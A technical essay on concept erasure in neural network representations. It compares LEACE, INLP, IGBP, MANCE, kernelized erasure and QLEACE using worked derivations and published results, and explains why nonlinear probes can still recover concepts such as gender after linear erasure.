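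The onion code can also be hard to detect, even with a nonlinear probe. For the 64-unit networks, a linear probe failed, and so did a standard nonlinear probe that had to output the whole sequence at once. Only probes that decoded one symbol at a time and used each result to find the next succeeded. If an eraser left information in such a form, an ordinary nonlinear probe could miss it, and the concept would look erased.

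### Angles and curved surfaces

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. If the erased label is the day itself, the seven class means span the plane of the circle, so LEACE removes the plane and the code disappears. A coarser label gives a different result. For "weekend", LEACE removes only the direction from the centre to the point midway between Saturday and Sunday. The days then lie on a line (a derivation):

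| Days | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.43, 0.43 |
| Friday, Monday | −0.97, 0.97 |
| Thursday, Tuesday | −0.78, 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 0 |

The average position is zero for both the weekend and the working days, but all seven positions are still distinct, so a nonlinear probe can identify the weekend without error.

Curved codes can behave the same way. Suppose a quantity $t$ is spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, the network stores it as the curve $(t, t^2)$, and the concept is whether $t$ lies in the middle half of its range. Before erasure, the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly. LEACE deletes that coordinate, flattening the curve, but $t$ remains, and two thresholds on $t$ recover the concept. This is again a derivation.

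#### The irreducibility test

A multidimensional code may simply consist of several one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for this. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable.
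- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a set of mutually exclusive categories, each with its own direction.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is *irreducible*. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. For a two-dimensional feature, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

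The test classifies codes rather than concepts. The balanced XOR example is therefore reducible, since $a$ and $b$ are independent and only the label combines them nonlinearly. The example with commas and full stops is a mixture. A continuous ring is irreducible, because one coordinate always restricts the other to two possible values. Seven separate points on a ring are strictly a mixture, because a line through any two of them is a lower-dimensional piece. In practice, though, the mixture index hardly separates them from a uniform ring. With the band width that Engels and colleagues use, the index is about 0.29 for seven equally common points and 0.22 for a uniform ring (a derivation).

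#### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and scored the part of the representation that each group reconstructed for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Few other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

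They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the representation of the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the representation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that word. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions, so a circular representation can exist without supporting this calculation.

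*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the circles but found that Llama-3.1-8B does not answer such questions by rotating around the circle of months. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The sums themselves lie on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The earlier interventions are compatible with this addition method, because changing the starting month changes the sum however the model computes it.

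Researchers also disagree about whether the model represents points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the representation towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

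When Gupta and colleagues moved representations around the circle in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that researchers do not fully understand what causes such stable regions, and that a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to look discrete.

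The leftover in the weekend example does not depend on this dispute, since it needs only seven points. But one of their results suggests a magnitude code for certainty. As prompts became less certain about which of two days was meant, representations moved towards the centre of the circle, by 21% to 27% at an even split, without turning towards the other day. These inward movements roughly cancel when averaged over all seven days. A linear eraser for "certain" versus "uncertain" would therefore remove little in this plane, although the model probably also encodes certainty in other directions.

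Most of the evidence for other curved codes also comes from ordered quantities. Lee and colleagues list spiral codes for numbers in three language models and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

### Gender and safety

None of these findings shows that what remains of gender or safety after linear erasure has nonlinear structure. Lee and colleagues argue that evidence about one feature does not carry over to other features, or even to the same feature in a different model. "Gender" may also refer to different variables in different studies. One study they review compares word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looks for gender bias in whole sentences. Most of the nonlinear codes in their survey are for days, months, numbers and positions, which have a natural order or cycle, while gender and safety have no obvious one. The survey lists gender and sycophancy among the concepts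 for which researchers have found linear directions.

A concept encoded along such directions may also be encoded nonlinearly. In the puzzle network, a linear probe failed even before erasure. For the GloVe vectors in the original INLP experiment, however, a linear classifier predicted gender perfectly before erasure, which a purely nonlinear code cannot explain. For nonlinear structure to account for what erasure left behind, the vectors would also have to encode gender nonlinearly, for instance through XORs with other features.

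The leakage figures from Avitan and colleagues can't show whether gender is encoded nonlinearly, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the information it reads is encoded. Their eraser is built on the assumption that natural representations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and it keeps each edit close to directions in which neighbouring representations vary. That assumption is about where representations lie, not how they encode gender. Stronger evidence would require finding a specific nonlinear function that carries gender and changing its value to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, as Csordás and colleagues did for symbols in a sequence.

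## What each explanation predicts for repeated erasure

When one erasure leaves part of a concept behind, researchers erase again by refitting LEACE, running INLP for more rounds, retraining a nonlinear probe after each edit, or erasing at every layer of the network. Repetition can show whether the leftover is linear information that the eraser missed. It is much less useful for telling a spread concept from nonlinear structure, because both leave equal class means and a difference that only a nonlinear probe can detect.

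### Running LEACE again

Applying LEACE a second time with the same labels and examples changes nothing. The first pass makes the class means equal, so the cross-covariance matrix is zero and the formula has no direction left to subtract. *LEACE* also shows that applying its projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. The result is the same whether the leftover consists of subtypes or a product of features, since neither contributes to the cross-covariance.

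Refitting on new examples affects only sampling error. In the earlier example, with 768 dimensions, 1,200 training examples and class means four standard deviations apart, the ideal linear classifier still got 77% of new examples right after LEACE. By the same approximation, a second LEACE fitted on another 1,200 examples would lower this to 71%, and so would a single LEACE fitted on all 2,400 (a derivation).

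A second pass can also remove more if the labels or the population change, for example by using finer labels or erasing within each task class. In the example with nurses and surgeons, LEACE left female nurses at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6 on the surviving line. A second LEACE fitted to nurses alone would remove that difference by deleting the line, along with all information about profession. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of within-class erasure in their experiments with biographies, training each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

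### A single feature under repeated INLP

INLP can leave linear information behind after a round, so repeating it makes sense. A small example with overlapping features shows what happens (a derivation). Let the concept be feature 1, with direction $u_1 = (1, 0)$, and let feature 2 have direction $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The features are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often:

$$x = f_1\,(1, 0) + f_2\,(0.6,\, 0.8)$$

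A least-squares classifier for $f_1$ has weights $\theta = (1, -0.75)$. These are perpendicular to $u_2$, so the classifier ignores feature 2 and reads feature 1 exactly. INLP then projects out $\theta$, which moves every point onto the line through $u_2$. The concept's direction keeps 60% of its length and now lies along the other feature:

$$x' = (0.6f_1 + f_2)\,(0.6,\, 0.8)$$

The class means still differ, so a second round removes this line too, erasing both features. LEACE measures along $\theta$ but subtracts along $u_1$, so its output is $f_2u_2$. This removes feature 1 completely and preserves feature 2 exactly.

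| Stage | What remains | Distance between class means | Least-squares classifier | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | Both features | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| INLP, one round | $0.6f_1 + f_2$ on a line | 1.2 | 50% | 100% |
| INLP, two rounds | Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE | $f_2u_2$ | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the concept is one linear feature and its class means are far apart, but the probe results look just like those from nonlinear structure. The four possible positions on the line are $-1.6$, $-0.4$, $0.4$ and $1.6$, and their sign always matches feature 2. A least-squares classifier splits the line at zero, so its accuracy on feature 1 is no better than chance, and an accuracy-based stopping rule would end INLP there. A nonlinear probe can still identify the concept every time. If feature 2 followed a normal distribution with the same variance instead,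 the linear classifier and the best nonlinear probe would both score 73%.

Overlap between features can leave information behind after INLP, but not after an exact LEACE. This information is linear and disappears once INLP has made the class means equal, though removing it may also remove neighbouring features. Comparing class means would reveal it even where classification accuracy does not.

If the leftover comes from a spread concept or nonlinear structure, repeated erasure should proceed differently. In the punctuation example, one round of INLP makes the means equal and leaves commas and full stops on either side of the words. The balanced four-corner pattern has equal means from the start. In both cases, any further classifier can fit only sampling noise, so INLP removes more or less arbitrary directions. One such round can destroy the whole leftover by accident in two dimensions, but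 it removes little in several hundred, and the nonlinear residue is still there when INLP stops.

### Why INLP needs so many rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. This does not by itself show that gender is spread over many features, because the number of INLP rounds does not measure how many features a concept has.

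For a least-squares classifier, we can derive the number of rounds exactly. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the representations, assumed invertible, and $\delta$ the difference between the two class means. The first classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Each later one minimises the same squared error while staying perpendicular to its predecessors, so after $k$ rounds INLP has removed the space spanned by

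$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\;\; \Sigma^{-2}\delta,\;\; \dots,\;\; \Sigma^{-k}\delta$$

The means become equal when this space contains $\delta$. This takes one round for each distinct variance among the principal axes along which the means differ. The example above has two such variances, 1.6 and 0.4, so it takes two rounds. In real representations the variances are practically all different, so INLP would have to remove every dimension to make the means exactly equal, even if the concept were a single feature. In practice it stops earlier, when the remaining difference is too small for a classifier to exploit.

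Stronger superposition can make INLP's first round more effective. Suppose that $n$ independent features of equal variance have random directions in $d$ dimensions, where $n$ and $d$ are both large. The first round leaves about $d/n$ of the squared length of the concept's direction if $n > d$, and about $n/d$ if $n < d$ (also a derivation). It therefore removes the least when there are about as many features as dimensions. When there are ten times as many features as dimensions, the data vary almost equally in all directions, so the classifier's direction nearly matches the concept's.

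Experiments with mean projection, which removes the difference between the class means, support this reading. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that one projection lowered linear accuracy on two gender classes of GloVe vectors to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Many directions can each predict gender even when a single projection protects against all linear classifiers. For example, if every coordinate equals the concept plus independent noise, every coordinate predicts the concept, but the class means differ along a single line.

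INLP's later rounds also had effects that were easy to mistake for deeper removal of gender. After 35 rounds, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human ratings on a standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But the researchers who proposed mean projection got an average correlation of 0.478 with one mean projection followed by 34 random ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions.

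Unneeded projections can also distort conclusions about where a network uses a concept. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasure with INLP hurt language modeling performance most at layer 6, whereas erasure with LEACE, which removed far fewer dimensions, hurt it most at layer 11 and only mildly before layer 8.

### The residue that outlasts INLP

The original GloVe result is unlikely to have come from INLP stopping too soon, the case in the second row of the table. A small neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP. INLP's extra rounds evidently did not target whatever the network used, as we would expect from either a spread concept or nonlinear structure.

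Results conflict for another type of probe, the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is a common nonlinear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues mention in a footnote that it fell to chance after INLP, but *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reports 94.4% with the same kind of classifier on the same GloVe data. Kernel settings or the number of INLP rounds may explain the difference. A probe at chance is weak evidence of erasure when another type of probe scores 85% on the same kind of edited vectors.

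In some language models that Avitan and colleagues tested, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, INLP leaves about as much gender and safety leakage as LEACE. Where INLP leaves less, the leakage that remains after LEACE could still be nonlinear, because INLP removes more dimensions and some of them may have carried part of it.

### Retraining a nonlinear probe

If a nonlinear probe can detect the leftover, an eraser can use that probe's own decisions to choose its next edit. IGBP, which Iskander and colleagues introduced, generalises INLP in this way:

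1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept. Its score $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its decision boundary is the surface where the score is zero.
2. Move every representation towards that boundary:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

3. Train a new network on the edited representations and repeat.

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the fraction sets the length of the step. If $f$ is linear, the formula is INLP's projection. A network with rectified units is linear within each region of its input space, so the step reaches the point where the local linear formula gives zero. If that point lies in another region, the network's actual score there may not be zero, which is one reason to repeat the step.

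Following the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would hardly move the examples that the probe classifies most confidently, because that gradient approaches zero as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1. IGBP's step grows with the probe's score instead, so it moves those examples furthest.

The following table shows how accurately new probes recovered gender. The nonlinear probe was a support vector machine for GloVe and a network with two hidden layers for biographies encoded by BERT.

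| Eraser | GloVe, linear probe | GloVe, nonlinear probe | Biographies, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% |

IGBP removes much more nonlinear information than the linear methods, but probes still predict the concept better than chance. On a dataset of tweets, the gap in a sentiment classifier's performance between two groups of writers fell quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off, while sentiment accuracy kept slowly declining. Larger probes brought only small gains. A correlation between the concept and the preserved task would produce such a plateau, but the experiments do not test whether this is the cause.

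#### Both kinds of leftover are erasable

IGBP can erase a concept whose original features were linear, so its success does not show that the leftover was nonlinear structure. In the punctuation example after LEACE, words are at 0, commas at 0.707 and full stops at $-0.707$. A network with two rectified units can compute the score $f(t) = |t| - 0.354$, which separates words from punctuation. One IGBP step moves commas to 0.354 and full stops to $-0.354$. Words move to one of the same two points, and if a little symmetric noise decides which, half go to each. By this derivation, the concept is then gone, but commas and full stops are still separate.

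The balanced four-corner pattern needs two rounds of erasure. The first probe can use $|x_1 + x_2| - 1$ and the second $|x_1 - x_2| - 1$. Under the same noise assumption, both classes end up equally spread over $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, so no classifier can tell them apart. A retrained probe needs only a learnable difference between the classes, whether that difference came from subtypes or from a product.

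### Small steps along the data: MANCE

MANCE also follows a nonlinear probe, but it tries to keep each edit within the region that natural representations occupy. For every representation in every round, it does the following:

1. Find the nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary. An estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally) sets how many directions to keep, with a minimum of eight.
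2. Compute the gradient of the probe's score and keep only the part that lies in those directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and rescale the result to a unit vector $\hat u$.
3. Replace $x$ with $x - \lambda\,(\hat u^\top x)\,\hat u$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is as large as possible, subject to a maximum of 64 and to a limit on the distance moved, which is a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

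MANCE runs for 60 rounds and retrains its probe every eight rounds. Avitan and colleagues applied it to the output of other erasers on the 39 text settings of their benchmark. The table gives average absolute leakage in percentage points.

| Earlier eraser | Alone, 1-point damage limit | With MANCE | Alone, 3-point damage limit | With MANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
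| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 1.5 |
| IGBP | 11.5 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |

MANCE covered at least as many settings as the earlier erasers, so a change in coverage cannot explain the drop. It also worked without any earlier eraser, leaving 4.5 points at the stricter limit and 2.4 at the looser one.

AmbCE++, the variant without the manifold constraint, did worse than MANCE with the same LEACE and CovMatch preparation. At the 1-point limit, AmbCE++ left 5.7 points over only 20 settings, while MANCE left 1.6 points over 33 settings. At the 3-point limit, AmbCE++ left 9.8 points over 30 settings, and MANCE left 0.0 over 37 settings. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold constraint, but AmbCE++ drops both the restriction to the neighbours' directions and the limit on how far each representation may move. A version that dropped only the restriction on directions would be a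 fairer test.

It is also unclear how MANCE's steps hide the concept. As with AmbCE++, a multiplier above 2 enlarges the component and reverses its sign instead of removing it. The average multiplier was 29.31 and the maximum was 64, which implies that at least 44% of the steps had a multiplier above 2. The distance limit keeps such steps small, but they still push representations past zero. This may mix the classes thoroughly, or it may produce a pattern that the benchmark's small, briefly trained probe fails to learn.

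The gender results suggest that the probe may be missing some remaining gender information. After LEACE, CovMatch and MANCE, its average accuracy on gender is no better than guessing the majority class, while accuracy on profession falls by only 1.4 points. Profession correlates strongly with gender, so representations that still predict profession this well should also partly predict gender. Avitan and colleagues caution that their measurements hold for a fixed probe and are not guaranteed to hold for others.

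*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could encode the concept cryptographically, and an erasure loop that stops when its own probe fails could not detect it.

#### Does MANCE show that representations are curved?

Because MANCE assumes that the data lie near a curved surface, its success might seem to favour nonlinear structure. Avitan and colleagues offer two direct measurements for sycophancy. The intrinsic dimension is 34 to 53, far below the number of coordinates, and the concept's local directions make large angles with a single global direction. (They call sycophancy their main nonlinear case here, despite their claim that linear methods already solve it.)

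Sparse linear features would produce both results. If a few dozen features are active on an input and vary continuously, representations near it vary in a few dozen dimensions, however many features the network stores. The local direction of a spread concept also changes from place to place. In the punctuation example, the probe's score rises towards commas on one side of the words and towards full stops on the other, so the local directions on the two sides are exactly opposite.

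The directions of the edits may be more informative than whether the edits succeed. For a concept with a few subtypes, one could check whether these directions cluster around a few fixed ones or change gradually from one representation to the next. Gradual change would suggest a curved code. Clustering would not establish that the concept consists of separate linear features, because a product can also produce a few fixed directions.

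### Erasing at every layer

LEACE protects a layer's output against linear classifiers, but the network's next layer is not linear. In the punctuation example, erasure leaves words at $t = 0$ and punctuation marks at $t = \pm0.707$. Two rectified units in the next layer can compute the positive parts of $t$ and $-t$, which sum to $|t|$. This sum averages 0 for words and 0.707 for punctuation, so a linear classifier can separate the classes again. In the four-corner example, $|x_1 + x_2|$ also separates the classes, since it is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ (both results are derivations). Under either explanation, one layer can turn nonlinear information left after erasure into information that a linear classifier can use.

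*Concept scrubbing*, which *LEACE* introduces, therefore erases the concept afresh at each layer:

1. Compute the representations at the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to them and apply it.
3. Pass the edited representations to the next layer, fit a new LEACE to what arrives there, and continue to the last layer.

The paper's reason for fitting erasers in sequence is that each edit changes the distribution of representations in later layers. Erasers fitted to each layer of the unedited network would therefore use the wrong means and covariances. The paper does not measure how much linear information reappears from the nonlinear structure left after erasure.

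The researchers used scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia language models. They measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size at every layer. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | Scrubbing with LEACE | Frequency alone |
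|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models depend on the directions that LEACE removes. But Pythia-12B's loss after erasure is higher than that of a predictor that sees no context. Missing information alone could not make a well-adapted model do this badly, so part of the increase must come from later layers receiving unfamiliar representations.

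Scrubbing also does not stop a network from using the concept nonlinearly. Within a layer, hidden units can compute $|t|$ and use the result before the next eraser acts on the layer's output. A high loss after scrubbing therefore shows that a model relies on linearly available information, but a low loss would not show that the model can do without the concept.

One could measure how much of its own leftover a network converts to linear form by applying LEACE at one layer and training a linear probe at the next. The test would need a control for context, because a language model can work out a word's part of speech from its neighbours. A noun is likely after "the", for example, even if the word's own representation contains no information about its part of speech. If more linear information returned than the context provides, the network itself would be decoding the leftover, not just an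 outside probe. This wouldn't show whether the concept was spread or a product, because the decoding would work equally well for both.

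## What each explanation predicts for kernelized and quadratic erasure

Once the class means are equal, a linear eraser has nothing left to remove. An eraser can instead compute nonlinear functions of the coordinates, such as squares and products, and apply linear erasure to the results. In the punctuation example, the squared position after LEACE is 0 for words and 0.5 for commas and full stops. In the four-corner example, the product of the two coordinates equals the label. This kind of eraser therefore has something to remove whether the concept is spread over linear features or encoded nonlinearly.

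### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

A *kernel* $\kappa(x, y)$ computes the inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$ of two transformed vectors, usually without computing $\phi(x)$ or $\phi(y)$. The transformed vectors lie in the kernel's *feature space*, whose coordinates are functions of $x$, not the features a network represents. This space can have infinitely many dimensions, as with the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$.

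Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, moved R-LACE, the game between a projection and a linear predictor, into such spaces:

1. Map every representation into the feature space. Evaluating the game exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the researchers approximate the space with 1,024 coordinates.
2. Find a projection $P$ that removes the one direction most useful to a linear predictor of the concept.
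3. Return to ordinary representations. The erased vector $P\phi(x)$ is usually not the image of any representation, so a small neural network $f$ learns to output a vector whose image comes close, called a *pre-image*.

The network minimises

$$\|P\phi(x) - \phi(f(x))\|^2 + \|(I-P)\,\phi(f(x))\|^2$$

The second term penalises any part of the new image that lies along the removed direction.

### Protection against one kernel only

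The researchers erased gender from GloVe vectors and trained new classifiers on the pre-images. Before erasure, every kernel classifier they tried was over 99% accurate. The table gives average accuracy after erasure. In the second column, the classifier uses exactly the same kernel as the eraser. In the others, it is either a kernel classifier with its own settings or a neural network with one hidden layer.

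| Eraser's kernel | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |

Kernelized erasure offers some protection against classifiers that use the same kernel, though the first three figures in that column have standard deviations of 11 to 16 points. It offers almost none against other nonlinear classifiers. As the bottom row shows, the nonlinear erasers did no better against these than ordinary linear erasure.

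We can learn little about erasure from some of the apparent successes. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every eraser, including the linear one, so its failure doesn't show that a nonlinear eraser removed more than the linear one did. A uniform mixture of all the kernels also scored 49% after linear erasure.

Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesised that erasure in the right feature space would protect against every nonlinear classifier, but concluded that their results contradict this. Their explanation is that each kernel defines different features, and that even a linear kernel's features are not a subset of a quadratic kernel's. But the polynomial kernels they describe, $(\gamma x^\top y + \alpha)^d$, have a positive constant $\alpha$. Expanding such a kernel gives every product of coordinates up to degree $d$, including the individual coordinates that a linear kernel uses.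 Two polynomial kernels of the same degree therefore allow exactly the same classifiers, and changing $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ only changes how heavily training penalises each term. If a classifier fails with one pair of settings and scores 98% with another at the same degree, the information was still present and the penalty caused the failure.

The erasure did little damage. The correlation between word-vector similarity and human ratings fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's representations of biographies, erasure with the Gaussian kernel lowered profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%. We would expect such small losses from an edit that left most of the gender information in place.

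### Linear features also predict the failure

Ravfogel and colleagues regard the success of kernel classifiers after linear erasure as concrete evidence that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly. The punctuation example shows why neither this success nor the failure to transfer supports that conclusion. In that example, the concept consists of two linear features. After LEACE, the position $u$ is 0 for words, which are half of the inputs, and $\pm0.707$ for commas and full stops.

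Take the kernel $(1+uv)^2 = 1 + 2uv + u^2v^2$, whose feature vector is $(1, \sqrt2\,u, u^2)$. The two classes have the same average in the first two coordinates and differ only in the third. LEACE applied in the feature space therefore fixes $u^2$ at its overall mean, 0.25, and leaves $u$ alone. The pre-image is the number $v$ whose feature vector is closest to the result, which minimises

$$2(v-u)^2 + (v^2 - 0.25)^2$$

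Setting the derivative to zero gives $v^3 + 0.75v = u$.

| Input | $u$ | Feature vector | After erasure | Pre-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.25) | 0 |
| Comma | 0.707 | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.25) | 0.62 |
| Full stop | −0.707 | (1, −1, 0.5) | (1, −1, 0.25) | −0.62 |

The pre-images have moved a little, but their absolute value still separates words from punctuation perfectly. The eraser held the square of the position constant but preserved the position itself, so a classifier can recompute the square. The slightly different objective of Ravfogel and colleagues, which sets the removed coordinate to zero and penalises it twice, does no better and puts the subtypes at $\pm0.48$.

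The balanced four-corner pattern behaves the same way. The quadratic kernel has a coordinate for the product $x_1x_2$, and erasing it leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ in place. The closest pre-images are the corners of a smaller square, $(\pm0.79, \pm0.79)$, and the product of their coordinates still reveals the label. The linear-feature and product-code explanations therefore both predict that protection will not transfer.

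Both examples also predict that a new classifier with the *same* quadratic kernel will succeed, but in the experiment, erasure gave partial protection against such a classifier. The penalty on the classifier's weights may explain some of this difference, since separating pre-images that are closer together requires larger weights.

### Equal mean embeddings

A more powerful kernel doesn't solve the problem by itself. For the Gaussian kernel, let $\phi(0)$ be the image of a word and $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ the images of a comma and a full stop. Swapping $a$ and $-a$ leaves the kernel values unchanged, so the line joining $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ is perpendicular to the difference between the class means. Linear erasure in the feature space removes that difference but doesn't shorten the line, and words end up at its midpoint (a derivation). LEACE left the same arrangement in the original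 space.

Akbari and colleagues note that linear erasure in a feature space is enough if the transformed representations are approximately Gaussian, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent.

Some kernels can detect every difference between two distributions. The *mean embedding* of a distribution is the average of the kernel's feature map $\phi(x)$ over its points. A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the quadratic kernel isn't, because its mean embedding depends only on means and second moments.

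If the edited representations of both classes have the same mean embedding under a characteristic kernel, their distributions are identical. The representation is then independent of the concept, and no classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

Kernelized erasure makes the average of $P\phi(x)$ the same for both classes, but the guarantee concerns averages of $\phi(v)$, where $v$ is an actual representation. In the punctuation example, an erased comma would need a pre-image with $v = 0.707$ and $v^2 = 0.25$ at once, and no such number exists. The pre-image step can only approximate these values, and the approximation reintroduces the concept. To meet the guarantee, an eraser must compare the two classes *after* producing the edited representations, which turns a linear problem in the feature space into a harder, nonlinear one.

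### Quadratic erasure

Another approach directly equalises the classes' lower-order statistics. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE from linear to polynomial predictors. If the classes have the same moments up to order $N$ (the averages of products of up to $N$ coordinates), then no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor. The converse holds for cross-entropy. Protection against quadratic predictors therefore requires the classes to have the same mean and covariance matrix.

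Their method, QLEACE, achieves this while moving the data as little as possible. It chooses a common mean $\bar m$ and covariance $\bar\Sigma$, and gives each class $i$ its own affine map:

$$T_i(x) = \bar m + \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\,(x - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of class $i$. In one dimension, the map shifts each class to the common mean and rescales it so that its standard deviation equals the average of the class standard deviations.

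Applying $T_i$ requires knowing the input's class, so QLEACE is suitable for editing a labelled dataset, but not for a system that must hide a new applicant's gender without asking for it.

Equal covariances are also not enough to erase subtypes. QLEACE's formula needs every class to vary, so we add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the punctuation example after LEACE. QLEACE then stretches the words into a wide bell curve and pulls the commas and full stops towards the centre as two narrow peaks. Both classes now have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.41, but the best nonlinear classifier still gets 84% of inputs right (a derivation).

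#### How quadratic erasure can add information

A map that depends on the label can add information about the label to the data. Suppose one class takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with probabilities $\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$, and an equally common class takes the same values with probabilities $\tfrac38, \tfrac14, \tfrac38$. The best possible classifier is 62.5% accurate. QLEACE stretches the first class's outer values to $\pm1.11$ and shrinks the second's to $\pm0.91$. The means and variances now match, but every nonzero value identifies its class, so the best classifier is 87.5% accurate (again a derivation).

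The same thing can happen with images. Before the edit, every pixel value lies within the same fixed range, so images of all classes lie in the same box. Quirke and Belrose explain that QLEACE turns this box into a different shape for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network may learn to recognise the shapes.

The experiments tested how erasing the class label from image datasets affects learning. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with every pixel coordinate normalised. The measure is the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. The label-free variant applies LEACE, then removes directions in which one class's covariance differs most from the average. The gradient-based variant adjusts the images themselves until the class means and covariances nearly match.

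| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free variant | Gradient-based variant | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |

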